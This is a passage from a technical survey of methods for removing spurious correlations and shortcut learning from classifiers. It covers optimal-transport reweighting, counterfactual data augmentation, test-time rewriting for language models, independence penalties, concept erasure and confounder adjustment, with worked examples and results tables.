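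Their alternative, POTER, sets the weights before training and without using any loss. It relies on optimal transport, which finds the way to rearrange one distribution into another with the least total movement. Here it rearranges the training set into a reference set of validation images that break the spurious correlation. For Waterbirds, these are 466 landbirds on water and 133 waterbirds on land. POTER measures movement as the squared distance between the representations of a training image and a reference image, computed by a network trained on other photographs. Training images can move only to reference images with the same label.

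The solution gives each training image i a number $f_i$, which measures how much the total cost would rise if that image had slightly more weight. POTER then sets

$$w_i \propto \exp(-f_i/\tau),$$

where a smaller τ makes the weights more unequal. It rescales the weights so that both classes count equally, caps the largest, and trains the network once.

A waterbird on open water gets a low weight because it is far from the waterbirds on land in the reference set. A landbird on land that is mislabelled as a waterbird also gets a low weight, because the bird doesn't match the references even though the background does. Weights can differ within a group. For example, a waterbird with both land and water behind it gets a higher weight than one on open water. Distance alone is not enough to set the weights, because many training images can be close to the same reference image. Optimal transport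 divides that reference image's limited share of the weight among them. When the researchers replaced optimal transport with distances to the nearest reference images, worst-group accuracy fell from 90.9% to 76.7%.

With 30% of training labels flipped, POTER's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 85.3%. The next-best method, an earlier one called END, had a published figure of 81.8%. When the researchers mislabelled 60% of the images in the rare groups and no others, POTER reached 78.3%. A method that corrects labels by looking at neighbouring images fell to 7.5%, presumably because most of a rare image's neighbours were mislabelled too. On a dataset of online comments, where the main imbalance is between toxic and harmless comments, POTER had no advantage at 30% noise.

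POTER needs no confounder labels for the training set, but it needs a validation set with reliable labels and examples of the rare groups. The Waterbirds validation set has unusually many such examples, but about 60 reference images were enough for a worst-group accuracy of 89.8%. Flipping 30% of the reference labels lowered it to 82.5%. The researchers leave open what to do when the validation set has no examples of a group.

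### Adding edited images to the training data

Every method so far needs some real examples of the rare groups, and additional confounders make those examples scarcer. Suppose a black patch also matches the type of bird in 90% of the 1,000 images, independently of the background within each type. The rarest groups then have five images instead of 50, and the effective sample size falls from 360 to about 130. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to DFR in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*. They add that even with extra weight, a handful of images covers little of the variety within a group.

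Their method, counterfactual knowledge distillation, makes new images instead. It first appeared in *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023), which applied it to detecting ovarian follicles in microscope images. It starts from a trained classifier and repeats the following steps:

1. For each training image, a generative model looks for a small edit that makes the classifier predict a different class.
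2. A teacher compares the original with the edited image and judges whether the object itself has changed class.
3. If it hasn't, the edited image joins the training set with its original label.
4. The classifier trains again on the enlarged set.

If a classifier relies on the background, the easiest way to change its prediction for a gull on water to "landbird" may be to turn the water into land. The teacher still recognises the bird as a gull, so the new image enters the training set as a waterbird on land, which can fill a group that was empty. The teacher's judgement is the auxiliary signal. The method needs no confounder labels because the teacher must recognise birds but doesn't have to know that the background is the problem.

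The teacher can be a person, though judging thousands of pairs is impractical. It can also be a model trained on data without the spurious correlation, or a program that checks the edit against an outline of the object. The model and the program both need privileged information. A team with plenty of uncorrelated data could train on it directly, so such teachers are more useful for experiments than in practice.

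The teacher also helps decide when to stop. If the validation set has the same spurious correlation as the training set, a classifier can achieve high validation accuracy by using the shortcut. Bender and colleagues instead measure feedback accuracy, the share of edits on validation images in which the teacher agrees that the object has changed class. A classifier that relies on the bird should produce edits that change the bird.

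The edits must be selective. An image editor that changes the bird along with the background turns a gull on water into a warbler on land, which only adds to a group that was already common. Bender and colleagues chose their editor partly because others made this mistake. They report that their method outperformed the alternatives on five datasets, particularly when data were scarce and the spurious correlation was strong. Two of them also worked on the favourable comparison mentioned earlier.

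### Rewriting the text at test time

Someone who uses a language model through a service usually cannot retrain it. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, correct the predictions instead. Another language model rewrites each text once for every value of the confounder. The original model classifies every version, and the method averages the results:

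$$f_w(x) = \sum_v w_v(x)\,M(x_v).$$

Here $x_v$ is the text rewritten to have confounder value v, M is the model's predicted probability that the label is 1, and the weights $w_v$ sum to 1. The user must know the confounder and its possible values but needs no labelled data.

The theory assumes the causal graph of the bird example, a model that has learned the training probabilities exactly, and an editor that changes only the confounder. If the weights also do not depend on the confounder value in the original text, the expected error stays the same however strongly the confounder and label are linked at test time. Setting each weight to the probability, in the training data, of its confounder value given the rest of the text makes this error as low as possible.

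For example, suppose a model classifies biographies as belonging to attorneys or paralegals, and 95% of the paralegals and 5% of the attorneys in its training data are women. Based on the job details alone, one biography has a 70% chance of belonging to a paralegal. The model would predict 98% for the female version of this biography and 11% for the male version. Averaging the two predictions with equal weights gives 54%. The optimal weights, 68% for the female version and 32% for the male one, recover the correct 70%.

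Equal weights therefore give the wrong probability, but they keep biographies in the right order. Changing the confounder shifts the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, by the same amount for every text, so a biography with stronger evidence always gets a higher average. Any other fixed weights also preserve this order, so in theory they achieve the same AUC as the optimal ones.

The optimal weights depend on training data that the user doesn't have. One estimate comes from how probable the language model finds each version of the text. This works if the model has learned how often such texts occurred in training and if the versions differ in probability only because of the confounder. A procedure called Select-CTTA runs three checks on unlabelled texts:

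- Changing the confounder must shift the predictions noticeably.
- The estimated weights must not pile up on one value.
- The weights must vary with the content in the way the theory predicts.

If any check fails, it uses equal weights.

Matton and colleagues tested six open-weight models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters, small by the standards of 2026. One task was to classify the biographies. The other was to grade solutions to maths problems when the user had added an opinion, such as "I think this solution is correct". The researchers fine-tuned the models on data in which the confounder strongly predicted the label, then reversed the link for testing. In one version of the fine-tuning the models learned to predict the whole text, and in the other only the answer. These are the average AUCs:

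| Task and fine-tuning | No correction | Select-CTTA | Model trained on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, whole text | 0.062 | 0.725 | 0.688 |
| Maths, answer only | 0.077 | 0.676 | 0.791 |
| Biographies, whole text | 0.271 | 0.930 | 0.938 |
| Biographies, answer only | 0.378 | 0.945 | 0.945 |

The uncorrected AUCs are far below 0.5, so the models were mostly following the confounder in the wrong direction. The correction came close to balanced training on the biographies, but on maths it did less well by accuracy than by AUC. With answer-only fine-tuning, the corrected models graded only 52.1% of solutions correctly, compared with 71.5% for balanced training. The correction also hurts performance when the confounder remains useful. On maths data with the same link as in training, it lowered the AUC of the models fine-tuned on whole texts from 0.961 to 0.725.

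Without fine-tuning, the correction raised the AUC from 0.113 to 0.609 on maths and from 0.762 to 0.792 on biographies. The maths gain is notable because the models already tended to agree with the user's opinion, without anyone having planted that shortcut.

### When the editor changes more than it should

An editing error can spoil test-time correction. If one version of a text is merely longer or clumsier than another, the language model assigns it a lower probability, which distorts the estimated weights. Select-CTTA's checks may detect the distortion, and using equal weights avoids it.

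Equal weights cannot correct for an edit that changes the content. Suppose the editor, while making the 70% biography male, also removes some of the paralegal's duties, so that the remaining details imply only a 50% chance. The average falls from 54% to 51%. A cleanly edited biography whose details imply a 65% chance gets 53%, so the 70% biography now ranks below it and the guarantee no longer holds.

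The maths edits carry no such risk, because a simple rule replaces the opinion sentence. For the biographies, Matton and colleagues used Claude Opus as the editor and had Claude Sonnet judge every rewrite. They also ran automatic checks for problems such as wrong length and leftover references to the wrong gender, and discarded rewrites that still failed after one correction. The corrected AUC changed by less than 0.01 when they altered the link between gender and occupation in the test data, so the editor left little trace of the original gender. This test would not detect damage that affected male and female biographies equally.

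No experiment used a deliberately faulty editor, and the test set favoured the real one, Claude Opus. The set included only paralegal biographies that Claude Opus could successfully rewrite as male, female and neutral. The reversed test needed 276 biographies of male paralegals, but the researchers had only 48 real ones, and they chose the attorneys to mirror this imbalance, with only 48 women. Claude Opus had therefore created at least 456 of the test's 582 biographies, so the experiment largely measures how well it can undo its own edits.

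## Penalising dependence on the confounder during training

Weights change how much each image counts in training, but they don't directly restrict what the network computes from it. Another approach adds a penalty to the loss whenever the representation differs between images with different backgrounds. Let φ(x) be the representation of image x, and let h be the final layer that turns it into a prediction. Training then minimises

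$$\text{loss}(h(\phi(x)),\,y) + \alpha D,$$

where D measures how far the representations of water images differ, as a group, from those of land images, and α sets the strength of the penalty. If D is zero, nobody can tell from a representation which background its image had. As with Group DRO, only training needs confounder labels.

### Three ways to measure the difference

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the largest gap that any function in a chosen set Ω can produce between the two groups' averages:

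$$\text{MMD} = \sup_{\omega \in \Omega}\Big(\mathbb{E}[\omega(\phi) \mid V=0] - \mathbb{E}[\omega(\phi) \mid V=1]\Big).$$

If Ω contains only linear functions, MMD compares the groups' means. Richer sets also pick up differences in spread or shape. A common choice, based on a Gaussian kernel, makes MMD zero only when the two distributions are identical. It also removes the need to search for the best ω, because the squared MMD reduces to average similarities between representations:

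$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{k}(\text{water},\text{water}) + \overline{k}(\text{land},\text{land}) - 2\,\overline{k}(\text{water},\text{land}).$$

The similarity $k(a,b) = \exp(-\lVert a-b\rVert^2/\gamma^2)$ is 1 when the representations $a$ and $b$ are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth $\gamma$ sets how quickly it falls.

Suppose each representation is a single number, and that two water images have the values 0 and 2 while two land images both have the value 1. Both groups have a mean of 1, so a comparison of means would miss the difference between them. The penalty detects it. With γ = 1, the average similarity is 0.51 within water, 1 within land and 0.37 between them, so the squared MMD is about 0.77.

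MMD compares two groups at a time, so ten kinds of background would need 45 separate terms. For confounders with many values, Makar and colleagues suggest the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion. It uses two tables of similarities between the n training examples, K for their representations and L for their confounder values. After centring both tables so that every row and column averages zero, the criterion is

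$$\text{HSIC} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\tilde K_{ij}\,\tilde L_{ij}.$$

The penalty is large when examples with similar confounder values also have similar representations. It also works for continuous signals, such as the length of an answer that a reward model scores.

A third option is to train an adversary, a second network that tries to predict V from the representation. The main network trains to predict the label and to make the adversary fail:

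$$\min_{h,\phi}\,\max_{a}\;\Big[\text{loss}_Y(h(\phi(x))) - \lambda\,\text{loss}_V(a(\phi(x)))\Big].$$

The adversary $a$ has the same role as ω in the definition of MMD, except that it has to be learned. If its training lags behind, the adversary can fail even though the representation still contains the background. A sensible check is to freeze the representation and train a new probe for V.

### Why a perfect classifier can fail the test

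Any of these penalties can do harm when the training data contain the spurious correlation. If 90% of the images on each background show the matching type of bird, a perfect classifier labels 90% of the water images and 10% of the land images as waterbirds. Its predictions differ greatly between backgrounds even though it ignores the background, so a strong penalty pushes training away from it.

The classifiers that pass are worse. A classifier that labels the same share r of images as waterbirds on both backgrounds must get at least 0.9 − r of the water images wrong and at least r − 0.1 of the land images. These sum to 0.8, so its accuracy can't exceed 60% when both backgrounds are equally common. A classifier that ignores the background can pass only by labelling both kinds of bird as waterbirds equally often, which makes it useless. Any useful classifier that passes must therefore use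 the background, typically by requiring stronger evidence to predict "waterbird" on water than on land.

One repair is to compute the penalty on data weighted so that bird and background are independent. The other is to compare backgrounds separately for each kind of bird.

| Data used for the comparison | Perfect classifier's "waterbird" rate on water | Rate on land |
|---|---|---|
| All images, unweighted | 90% | 10% |
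| All images, weighted | 50% | 50% |
| Waterbirds only | 100% | 100% |
| Landbirds only | 0% | 0% |

The first two rows test marginal independence, $f(X) \perp V$, and the last two test conditional independence, $f(X) \perp V \mid Y$. The two requirements generally conflict on unweighted data.

### Counterfactual invariance

Which requirement is right depends on how the data arose, as Veitch and colleagues showed in 2021. They start from a stricter goal. Let X(v) be the input as it would have been with confounder value v and everything else that v doesn't affect unchanged. A predictor is counterfactually invariant if

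$$f(X(v)) = f(X(v')) \quad \text{for all } v, v'.$$

Ordinary data never contain both versions of the same photograph, so nobody can check this condition directly. But it implies an independence that ordinary data can reveal:

- When the label shapes the input, as the kind of bird shapes a photograph, an invariant predictor satisfies conditional independence.
- When the input shapes the label, as a review's text shapes its helpfulness votes, and V and Y share a common cause but there is no selection, it satisfies marginal independence.
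- When the input shapes the label but a purely spurious correlation comes from selection alone, it satisfies conditional independence again.

An invariant predictor uses only the part of the input that V doesn't affect. In the photographs, that part is the bird, which still correlates with the background because waterbirds are more common on water. Among waterbirds alone, the correlation disappears. In the review example, the unaffected part of the text is already independent of sentiment. But helpfulness depends both on that text and on a common cause of helpfulness and sentiment, so helpfulness is a collider, and comparing only the helpful reviews would create a correlation between that text and sentiment.

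A classifier can pass the right test without being invariant to the confounder. Suppose it recognises left-facing gulls only on water and right-facing gulls only on land. If both directions are equally common on each background, it recognises half the gulls on each and passes, but changing the background would flip its prediction for every gull.

Veitch and colleagues tested the two penalties by fine-tuning BERT, an early language model, on product reviews. In one experiment, the label was the review's score, which shapes the text, and they altered the words "the" and "a" to carry a planted confounder. Reversing the alteration changed 1.4% of predicted labels under the best conditional penalty and 2.8% under the best marginal one. In another, the model predicted whether a product was in the clothing category, with the review's sentiment as the confounder. The marginal penalty made these predictions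 more sensitive to swapping positive and negative adjectives, the kind of damage we would expect from the bird arithmetic.

When the task was to predict helpfulness, the marginal penalty was the right one and gave the best results on shifted data. Another experiment used a natural confounder in a dataset of sentence pairs, where words such as "not" often accompany the label "contradiction". The conditional penalty raised worst-group accuracy substantially there, while the marginal penalty didn't improve on ordinary training. When the conditional penalty was too strong, the model gave the same answer to every input, which reduced worst-group accuracy to zero.

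### Combining the penalty with weights

Makar and colleagues set out the basic auxiliary-label method in 2022 by putting importance weights and an MMD penalty into one objective:

$$\min_{h,\phi}\;\sum_i u_i\,\ell\big(h(\phi(x_i)),y_i\big) + \alpha\,\widehat{\text{MMD}}^2\big(P^{u}_{\phi_0},P^{u}_{\phi_1}\big).$$

The weights $u_i$ make the label and confounder independent, $\ell$ is the loss on one example, and $P^{u}_{\phi_v}$ is the weighted distribution of representations with confounder value $v$. The weights make training noisy, and the penalty reduces that noise by ruling out models that respond to the background. It shouldn't rule out the desired model, which depends only on the bird.

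If a linear model's MMD is at most τ, its weight along the direction of Δ can't exceed $\tau/\lVert\Delta\rVert$, where Δ is the difference between the average water image and the average land image. The MMD penalty therefore targets the direction in which backgrounds differ, whereas the standard penalty on large parameters shrinks weights in all directions, including those that distinguish birds. The MMD penalty is strictest when the backgrounds look very different, which is also when the shortcut is easiest to learn.

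A network can overfit the penalty as well as the labels, so its MMD may be near zero on training images but much larger on new ones. Makar and colleagues therefore choose α and the bandwidth in two steps.

1. Compute the weighted MMD on each of five validation folds, and reject any model whose average differs significantly from zero (p < 0.05).
2. Among the models that remain, choose the one with the best predictive performance.

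The first step is a fairly lenient filter. With only five folds, a model may pass even if its dependence on the background varies a lot from fold to fold.

Their main guarantee concerns the loss on a new mix of birds and backgrounds. If the MMD under the unconfounded distribution is at most τ, then for any mix $P_t$ in the family described earlier,

$$R_{P_t}(f) < R_{P^\circ}(f) + 2\tau,$$

where R is the expected loss. The proof first shows that, within each class, changing the background can change the average loss by at most τ divided by the class's share of the data. A new mix moves some fraction of each class from one background to the other. That fraction is always below one, so each of the two classes adds less than τ. In the bird example, going from independence to a 90% match moves 40% of each class, so the loss can rise by at most 0.8τ.

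The proof requires that the representation determine the label exactly and that Ω contain both the loss and its product with the label. The result also bounds only the gap between the two losses, so a classifier that is equally bad on every mix satisfies it.

In the bird experiment, Makar and colleagues fine-tuned a large image network with 1% of the labels flipped at random, and repeated the procedure in 20 simulations. When the training data had a 90% match, the combined method was the most robust, especially on mixes far from the training mix. Most of the gain came from using the weighted MMD during training, and the two-step selection added more. The model trained with the unweighted penalty was fairly robust but performed poorly, as expected from the 60% ceiling.

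More surprisingly, the MMD penalty also helped when bird and background were already independent in training. That benefit seems to depend on clear backgrounds. The researchers hand-picked 200 land and 300 water scenes because many of the original water scenes mostly showed reflected trees. With the full set of scenes, no method was clearly better on independent data, but the penalty's advantage on correlated data largely remained.

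The conditional penalty also fits the causal graph of the bird example, but it did worse than the weighted one. Makar and colleagues blame small batches. If a batch has 16 images and one class makes up 10% of the data, the penalty compares two distributions using about two images from that class. In their tests, the gap between the two penalties was particularly large at this batch size.

The chest X-ray experiment mentioned earlier used real scans, although the researchers created the link between sex and pneumonia by leaving out many healthy women. They ran five simulations. These are the average AUCs, with standard errors in brackets:

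| Method | Sex and disease independent | Same link as in training |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and MMD penalty | 0.75 (0.006) | 0.85 (0.007) |
| Conditional MMD penalty | 0.71 (0.024) | 0.73 (0.050) |
| Unweighted MMD penalty | 0.70 (0.013) | 0.75 (0.033) |
| Weights alone | 0.69 (0.019) | 0.86 (0.010) |
| Ordinary training | 0.62 (0.066) | 0.71 (0.063) |
| REx | 0.57 (0.036) | 0.60 (0.038) |

REx, the last method, penalises differences in loss between groups without weighting the data. The combined method beats weights alone by about three standard errors, which is reasonable evidence that the penalty helps, but its lead over the conditional penalty is less than two standard errors. The test removed the link between sex and disease but never reversed it, so it was milder than the hardest bird tests.

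The method requires a known confounder, and its basic form handles only one binary V. Every group must contain some examples. Most importantly, the correlation must be purely spurious. If V affects the outcome directly, predictions can be uncorrelated with V and still be biased, as Pfeuffer and colleagues argued in 2026. Makar and colleagues found that some dependence on the background remained even in the favourable bird experiment.

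### Comparing group averages

A more recent method avoids comparing whole distributions. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, compute the average representation of each group and derive two directions from these averages. The spurious direction, $\Delta_{\text{spur}}$, is the average difference between backgrounds within a class. The core direction, $\Delta_{\text{core}}$, is the average difference between classes on the same background. They then measure how strongly the final layer responds to each:

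$$S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{\langle\beta_j,\Delta_{\text{spur}}\rangle}{\sqrt{\beta_j^\top\Sigma\,\beta_j}}, \qquad C = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{\langle\beta_j,\Delta_{\text{core}}\rangle}{\sqrt{\beta_j^\top\Sigma\,\beta_j}}.$$

Here $\beta_j$ holds the final layer's weights for class j, m is the number of classes, and Σ is the covariance of the representations. S is roughly how many standard deviations a class score moves when the background changes but the bird doesn't. Training minimises a worst-group loss, as in Group DRO, plus $\lambda_s S - \lambda_c C$. Because S compares backgrounds within a class, the penalty on S is conditional and doesn't penalise a perfect classifier.

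In the setting they analyse, if the rare groups do worst, the worst-group error is $\Phi\big(\tfrac{1}{2}(S - C)\big)$, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With C = 3, reducing S from 1 to 0 would lower the error from 16% to 7%.

The gains in practice are smaller. On coloured digits, with colour as the confounder and a correlation level of 95%, adding both terms raised worst-group accuracy from 70.7% to 72.8%. At 99%, the method reached 56.0%, compared with 47.5% for the next-best method. On Waterbirds, it reached 91.2%. Park and colleagues report 78.6% for Group DRO, but Jo and colleagues report 90.6% in their comparison, so the improvement over a well-tuned Group DRO may be less than one percentage point.

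Weighting can't help when a group has no training examples. In a test that removed one combination of digit class and colour from training, the proposed method's worst-group accuracy was 59.6%, against 44.1% for Group DRO and 9.7% for ordinary training. A plausible reason is that the other class still appears in both colours, which shows the direction in which colour changes the representation. This would help only if colour changes the representations of both classes in a similar way.

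### Erasing the confounder after training

Linear concept erasure edits the representations of a network that has already finished training. *LEACE* (2023) proves that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess at V exactly when the average representation is the same for every value of V. An eraser therefore only has to equalise the averages. The LEACE formula does this with the smallest possible mean squared change:

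$$r(x) = x - W^{+}P\,W\,(x - \mathbb{E}[x]).$$

W rescales the representations so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the part that correlates with V, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. If V is binary, the formula removes at most one direction. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes an earlier method, RLACE, which treats the same problem as an adversarial game between a linear predictor and a projection. LEACE doesn't need this game and ran about a hundred times faster.

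In a test on biographies, the LEACE researchers erased gender from BERT's representations before a classifier predicted each person's profession. Accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, while the typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when the researchers refitted the classifier to the erased representations, the gap rose to 0.158.

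A theorem in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests one reason. When a binary label is correlated with a binary V, any representation that hides V from linear classifiers both overall and among examples with the same label also loses all linear information about the label. Ordinary erasure hides V overall, so it must leave some trace of V within the classes if it keeps any linear information about the label.

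The bird example shows how this happens. Suppose a linear score is one point higher for waterbirds than for landbirds on either background. At a 90% match, equalising the average score across backgrounds requires lowering every score on water by 0.8 relative to land. If landbirds on land score 0, the other averages are:

- 1 for waterbirds on land
- 0.2 for waterbirds on water
- −0.8 for landbirds on water

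The gap between the two common groups has shrunk from 1 point to 0.2. The score also depends on the background in the reverse direction, as it does for the classifiers that pass the unweighted penalty.

Task-Conditional LEACE, the alternative from He and colleagues, equalises the averages separately within each class. With a binary label and a binary V, this removes at most two directions. A linear classifier can still predict V to the extent that the label reveals it.

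Task-conditional LEACE was tested on 19,237 chest X-rays, with the aim of hiding whether a patient had a chest tube while preserving the diagnosis of a collapsed lung. The concern was privacy, but chest tubes are also a known shortcut for this diagnosis. The diagnosis alone predicts the tube with an AUC of about 0.89. After ordinary LEACE, the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, even though an attacker using only the erased representations predicted it less accurately than the diagnosis alone did. The task-conditional version recovered most of the diagnostic performance that linear classifiers had lost to LEACE, and it leaked about as much information about the tube within each diagnosis as LEACE did.

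Neither version protects against nonlinear classifiers. In the earlier example with values 0 and 2 on water and 1 and 1 on land, the means are already equal, so LEACE changes nothing. A classifier that checks whether the value is close to 1 still identifies the background every time. This happens in real representations too, as when Spangher and colleagues' neural network recovered the erased concept. Kernel-based erasers can target nonlinear patterns, but those fitted with one kernel protect poorly against other kernels. *LEACE* conjectures that blocking every nonlinear classifier without damaging the rest of the representation is computationally intractable unless the researcher knows in detail how the data arose.

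## Modelling the confounder's effect and subtracting it

Penalties and erasure try to make a model's predictions unrelated to the confounder. That makes sense for image backgrounds, which don't affect what kind of bird is in the picture, but some confounders do affect the outcome. Age, for example, raises the risk of many diseases and also changes how a brain looks on a scan. Pfeuffer and colleagues argue that shortcut learning in such cases is omitted-variable bias, which arises when a regression leaves out a variable that affects the outcome and correlates with an included variable. The regression then attributes both variables' effects to the included one. The usual remedy is to add the missing variable as a control, and their 2026 paper adapts this to deep networks.

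### How a network absorbs the missing effect

Suppose a hospital wants to predict a disease score Y from brain scans. Let X be how old the brain looks on the scan, and let Z be the patient's age. (Z is the paper's letter for the confounder.) All three are differences from the average, and

$$X = Z + e, \qquad Y = X + 2Z + \text{noise}.$$

Here e is the part of the brain's appearance that age doesn't explain. Z and e are independent Gaussians with equal variance. An extra unit of brain ageing adds 1 to the disease score, and an extra unit of age adds another 2 by separate routes, perhaps through the heart.

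A network that receives only the scan has to estimate the patient's age from it. Because Z and e contribute equally to X, the best estimate is X/2. The network therefore learns X + 2(X/2) = 2X, twice the true effect. If a patient of average age has a brain that looks two units too old, the network predicts 4 instead of 2.

The general result has the same form. When the effects of X and Z add together, a model trained on X alone learns

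$$\hat f_X(X) = f_X(X) + \mathbb{E}[f_Z(Z) \mid X].$$

The last term is the bias, the average direct effect of Z among patients with that scan. More data doesn't remove it, because 2X is the most accurate prediction from the scan alone in this population. If Z and e each have variance 1, its mean squared error is 2 plus the noise variance, compared with 4 plus the noise variance for predicting X. But in a clinic where every patient is average age, the mean squared error of predicting X is just the noise variance, and predicting 2X increases it by 1.

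### Regressing the confounder out

A common repair keeps the trained network and subtracts whatever Z explains from its predictions. Among patients of age Z, the average prediction is 2Z, so the corrected prediction is 2X − 2Z = 2e. This has no correlation with age, but it is still wrong. The true effect of the scan is X, and subtracting its average at each age leaves X − Z = e. The repair has removed age from the predictions without undoing the doubling. (The same can happen when someone subtracts the effect of length from a reward model's score.)

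The order of the steps matters. If the hospital first regresses age out of X, a step called orthogonalisation, and then fits a new model to what remains, it gets the correct coefficient of 1 on e. Weber, Ingrisch and colleagues (2023) followed this order in *Post-hoc Orthogonalization for Mitigation of Protected Feature Bias in CXR Embeddings*. They used linear regression to remove age, sex and race from the chest X-ray representations of three networks, then trained new disease classifiers on the result.

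Before the correction, an extra ten years of age raised one classifier's predicted odds of fluid around the lungs by about half. Afterwards, the coefficients of age, sex and race were exactly zero. The algebra guarantees this, so it is not evidence that the method removes nonlinear relationships. The drop in AUC for predicting sex from one network's representations, from 0.979 to 0.507, is more informative, although this test also used a linear classifier. The correction barely harmed disease prediction. The average AUC fell by at most 1.4% on one dataset, and rose by 1.8% for one of the networks on the other.

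Weber and colleagues compute the correction for new patients from those patients' own ages, sexes and races, so their method needs a batch of new patients. *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models* recommends estimating the confounder's effect from the training data only, then using that estimate to correct the test data.

Subtraction can also add information about the confounder. *Confound-leakage* (Hamdan, Love and colleagues, 2023) reports that removing confounders can itself cause leakage. Suppose a feature is always 0 or 1, and the correction subtracts 0.3 for men. The values −0.3 and 0.7 now occur only for men, so a decision tree can identify a patient's sex from the corrected feature.

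Regressing out the confounder also removes too much when the label affects the input, as the kind of bird affects a photograph. Chaibub Neto (2020), in *Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment as an alternative to linear residualization*, shows that it leaves only a fraction $1 - r^2$ of the covariance between a feature and the label that the label creates, where $r$ is the correlation between the label and the confounder. If birds match their backgrounds in 90% of photographs, $r$ is 0.8 and only 36% of that covariance remains.

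His alternative is to regress each feature on both the label and the confounder, then subtract only the confounder's part. A feature that responds only to the bird would not change. Adjusting a new image requires the confounder's value but not the label. The proof covers covariances, while the claim of better predictions is supported by a few special cases and by simulations with two features and two confounders. When the true relationships weren't linear, some confounding remained.

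### Forcing independence during training

The hospital could instead train the network with the constraint that its average prediction be the same at every age. A linear predictor cX has an average of cZ among patients of age Z, so it satisfies the constraint only if c = 0. In this Gaussian example, nonlinear predictors must also ignore the scan to satisfy it.

The proof in the 2026 paper reaches the constrained solution by repeating two operations. One subtracts the average prediction at each age, and the other finds the closest function that uses only the scan. In our example, each repetition halves the coefficient of X, so the prediction goes from 2X to X, then X/2, X/4, and so on towards zero. The first repetition gives the correct coefficient, but only by coincidence.

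### Giving the confounder its own term

If the hospital fits Y to X and Z together, it recovers the correct coefficients of 1 and 2. The regression in effect compares patients of the same age, whose brains differ only by e. Here is how much each approach would credit to the scan of a patient with Z = 1 and X = 3, so that e = 2:

| Approach | Effect credited to the scan | This patient |
|---|---|---|
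| Train on the scan alone | 2X | 6 |
| Train on the scan alone, then regress Z out | 2e | 4 |
| Force a linear predictor to be uncorrelated with Z | 0 | 0 |
| Include Z as a control variable | X | 3 |
| Include Z, then regress it out of the scan's effect | e | 2 |

With a deep network, the obvious method is to train the scan's term and the age term at the same time, as neural additive models do when they sum the outputs of separate networks, one per input. But a large network can find a function g of the scan X that equals the patient's age Z for every training patient, if only by memorising them. The models X + 2Z and X + 2g(X) then fit the training data equally well, as does any mixture of the two, so we can't tell from the training loss how much of age's effect has ended up in the scan's term.

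This problem is called concurvity, a nonlinear version of collinearity in ordinary regression. It can happen even with a single linear layer. If the layer has more features than there are training examples, and the features are varied enough, some combination of them will match any list of ages exactly. *A Functional Extension of Semi-Structured Networks* (2024) gives a practical example where the deep part of a model absorbed almost all of the linear effect that belonged to its interpretable part.

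Earlier work dealt with this by keeping the two parts uncorrelated. *Semi-Structured Distributional Regression* (2020) orthogonalises the network's second-to-last layer, *A New PHO-rmula for Improved Performance of Semi-Structured Networks* (2023) discusses doing this during or after training, and *Curve Your Enthusiasm* (2023) adds a penalty on correlation between the terms. Orthogonalising gives a unique answer, but that answer is e, and the hospital wanted X. If the network has absorbed some multiple λ of age, its output is X + λZ, and subtracting the average at each age leaves e whatever λ is.

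### Refitting the last layer

To recover X, Pfeuffer and colleagues avoid training the whole network and the confounder's term together:

1. Split the data in half and train a network on one half in the ordinary way.
2. Use this network to compute representations of the images in the other half.
3. On that other half, fit a new last layer that predicts the outcome from the representation and Z together.
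4. Swap the halves, repeat the process, and average the two models.

Fitting only the last layer leaves far fewer parameters that could imitate Z. In the paper's standard simulation, the last layer had 32 features, while the whole network had about 21,000 parameters. The two stages need separate halves of the data because a network's representations of its own training images already reflect those images' outcomes, which would bias the refit. Swapping the halves, known as cross-fitting, lets every image contribute to both stages.

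The refit also uses a ridge penalty, which discourages large coefficients on the representation. For a numerical outcome, the coefficients are

$$\hat\beta_X = (\Phi^\top M \Phi + \lambda I)^{-1}\Phi^\top M y,$$

where each row of Φ is the representation of one image, y lists the outcomes (both centred on their averages), M removes whatever Z explains, and λ now sets the strength of the ridge penalty. In the hospital example, M turns X into e and Y into e plus noise, which gives a coefficient of 1. The model then applies that coefficient to the original X. What remains of the outcome, Y − X, gives the coefficient of 2 on Z.

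A strong ridge penalty can shift credit back to the confounder. If it shrinks the coefficient on X from 1 to 0.8, the coefficient on Z rises from 2 to 2.2. The authors choose the penalty strength λ that gives the lowest loss on validation data. Their proof that the coefficients converge requires λ to become negligible relative to the number of examples, and it treats the trained network as fixed.

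### Averaging over the confounder

When a new scan arrives, the hospital may not want the patient's own age to affect the prediction. It can put the scan into the fitted model once with each age in the training data, then average the results:

$$\hat y(x) = \sum_z P(z)\,\hat{\mathbb{E}}[Y \mid X=x, Z=z].$$

In the example, 2Z averages to zero, so the prediction is X. The hospital doesn't need the patient's age or an edited scan, because only the age term changes. It can also use another clinic's age distribution. If patients there are one unit older on average, the prediction becomes X + 2. When a patient's age is known and there is no objection to using it, X + 2Z is more accurate than either prediction.

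### Results on simulated images and brain scans

The simulations used small images with three bright strips. Two strips tracked the confounder, but only one of them affected the outcome. The third affected the outcome independently. Each experiment ran 50 times, with training sets from 400 to 25,600 images.

With the confounder as a control variable, the bias in the estimated image effect shrank towards zero as the training set grew, however strong the confounder's effect. Without this control, the bias remained and was larger when the confounder's effect was stronger. Regressing the confounder out afterwards didn't remove the bias. Training the image and confounder terms together eventually approached the right answer, but needed more data. The refitting method performed almost identically with networks of about 9,000 to 531,000 parameters, while joint training had a higher error at every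 sample size.

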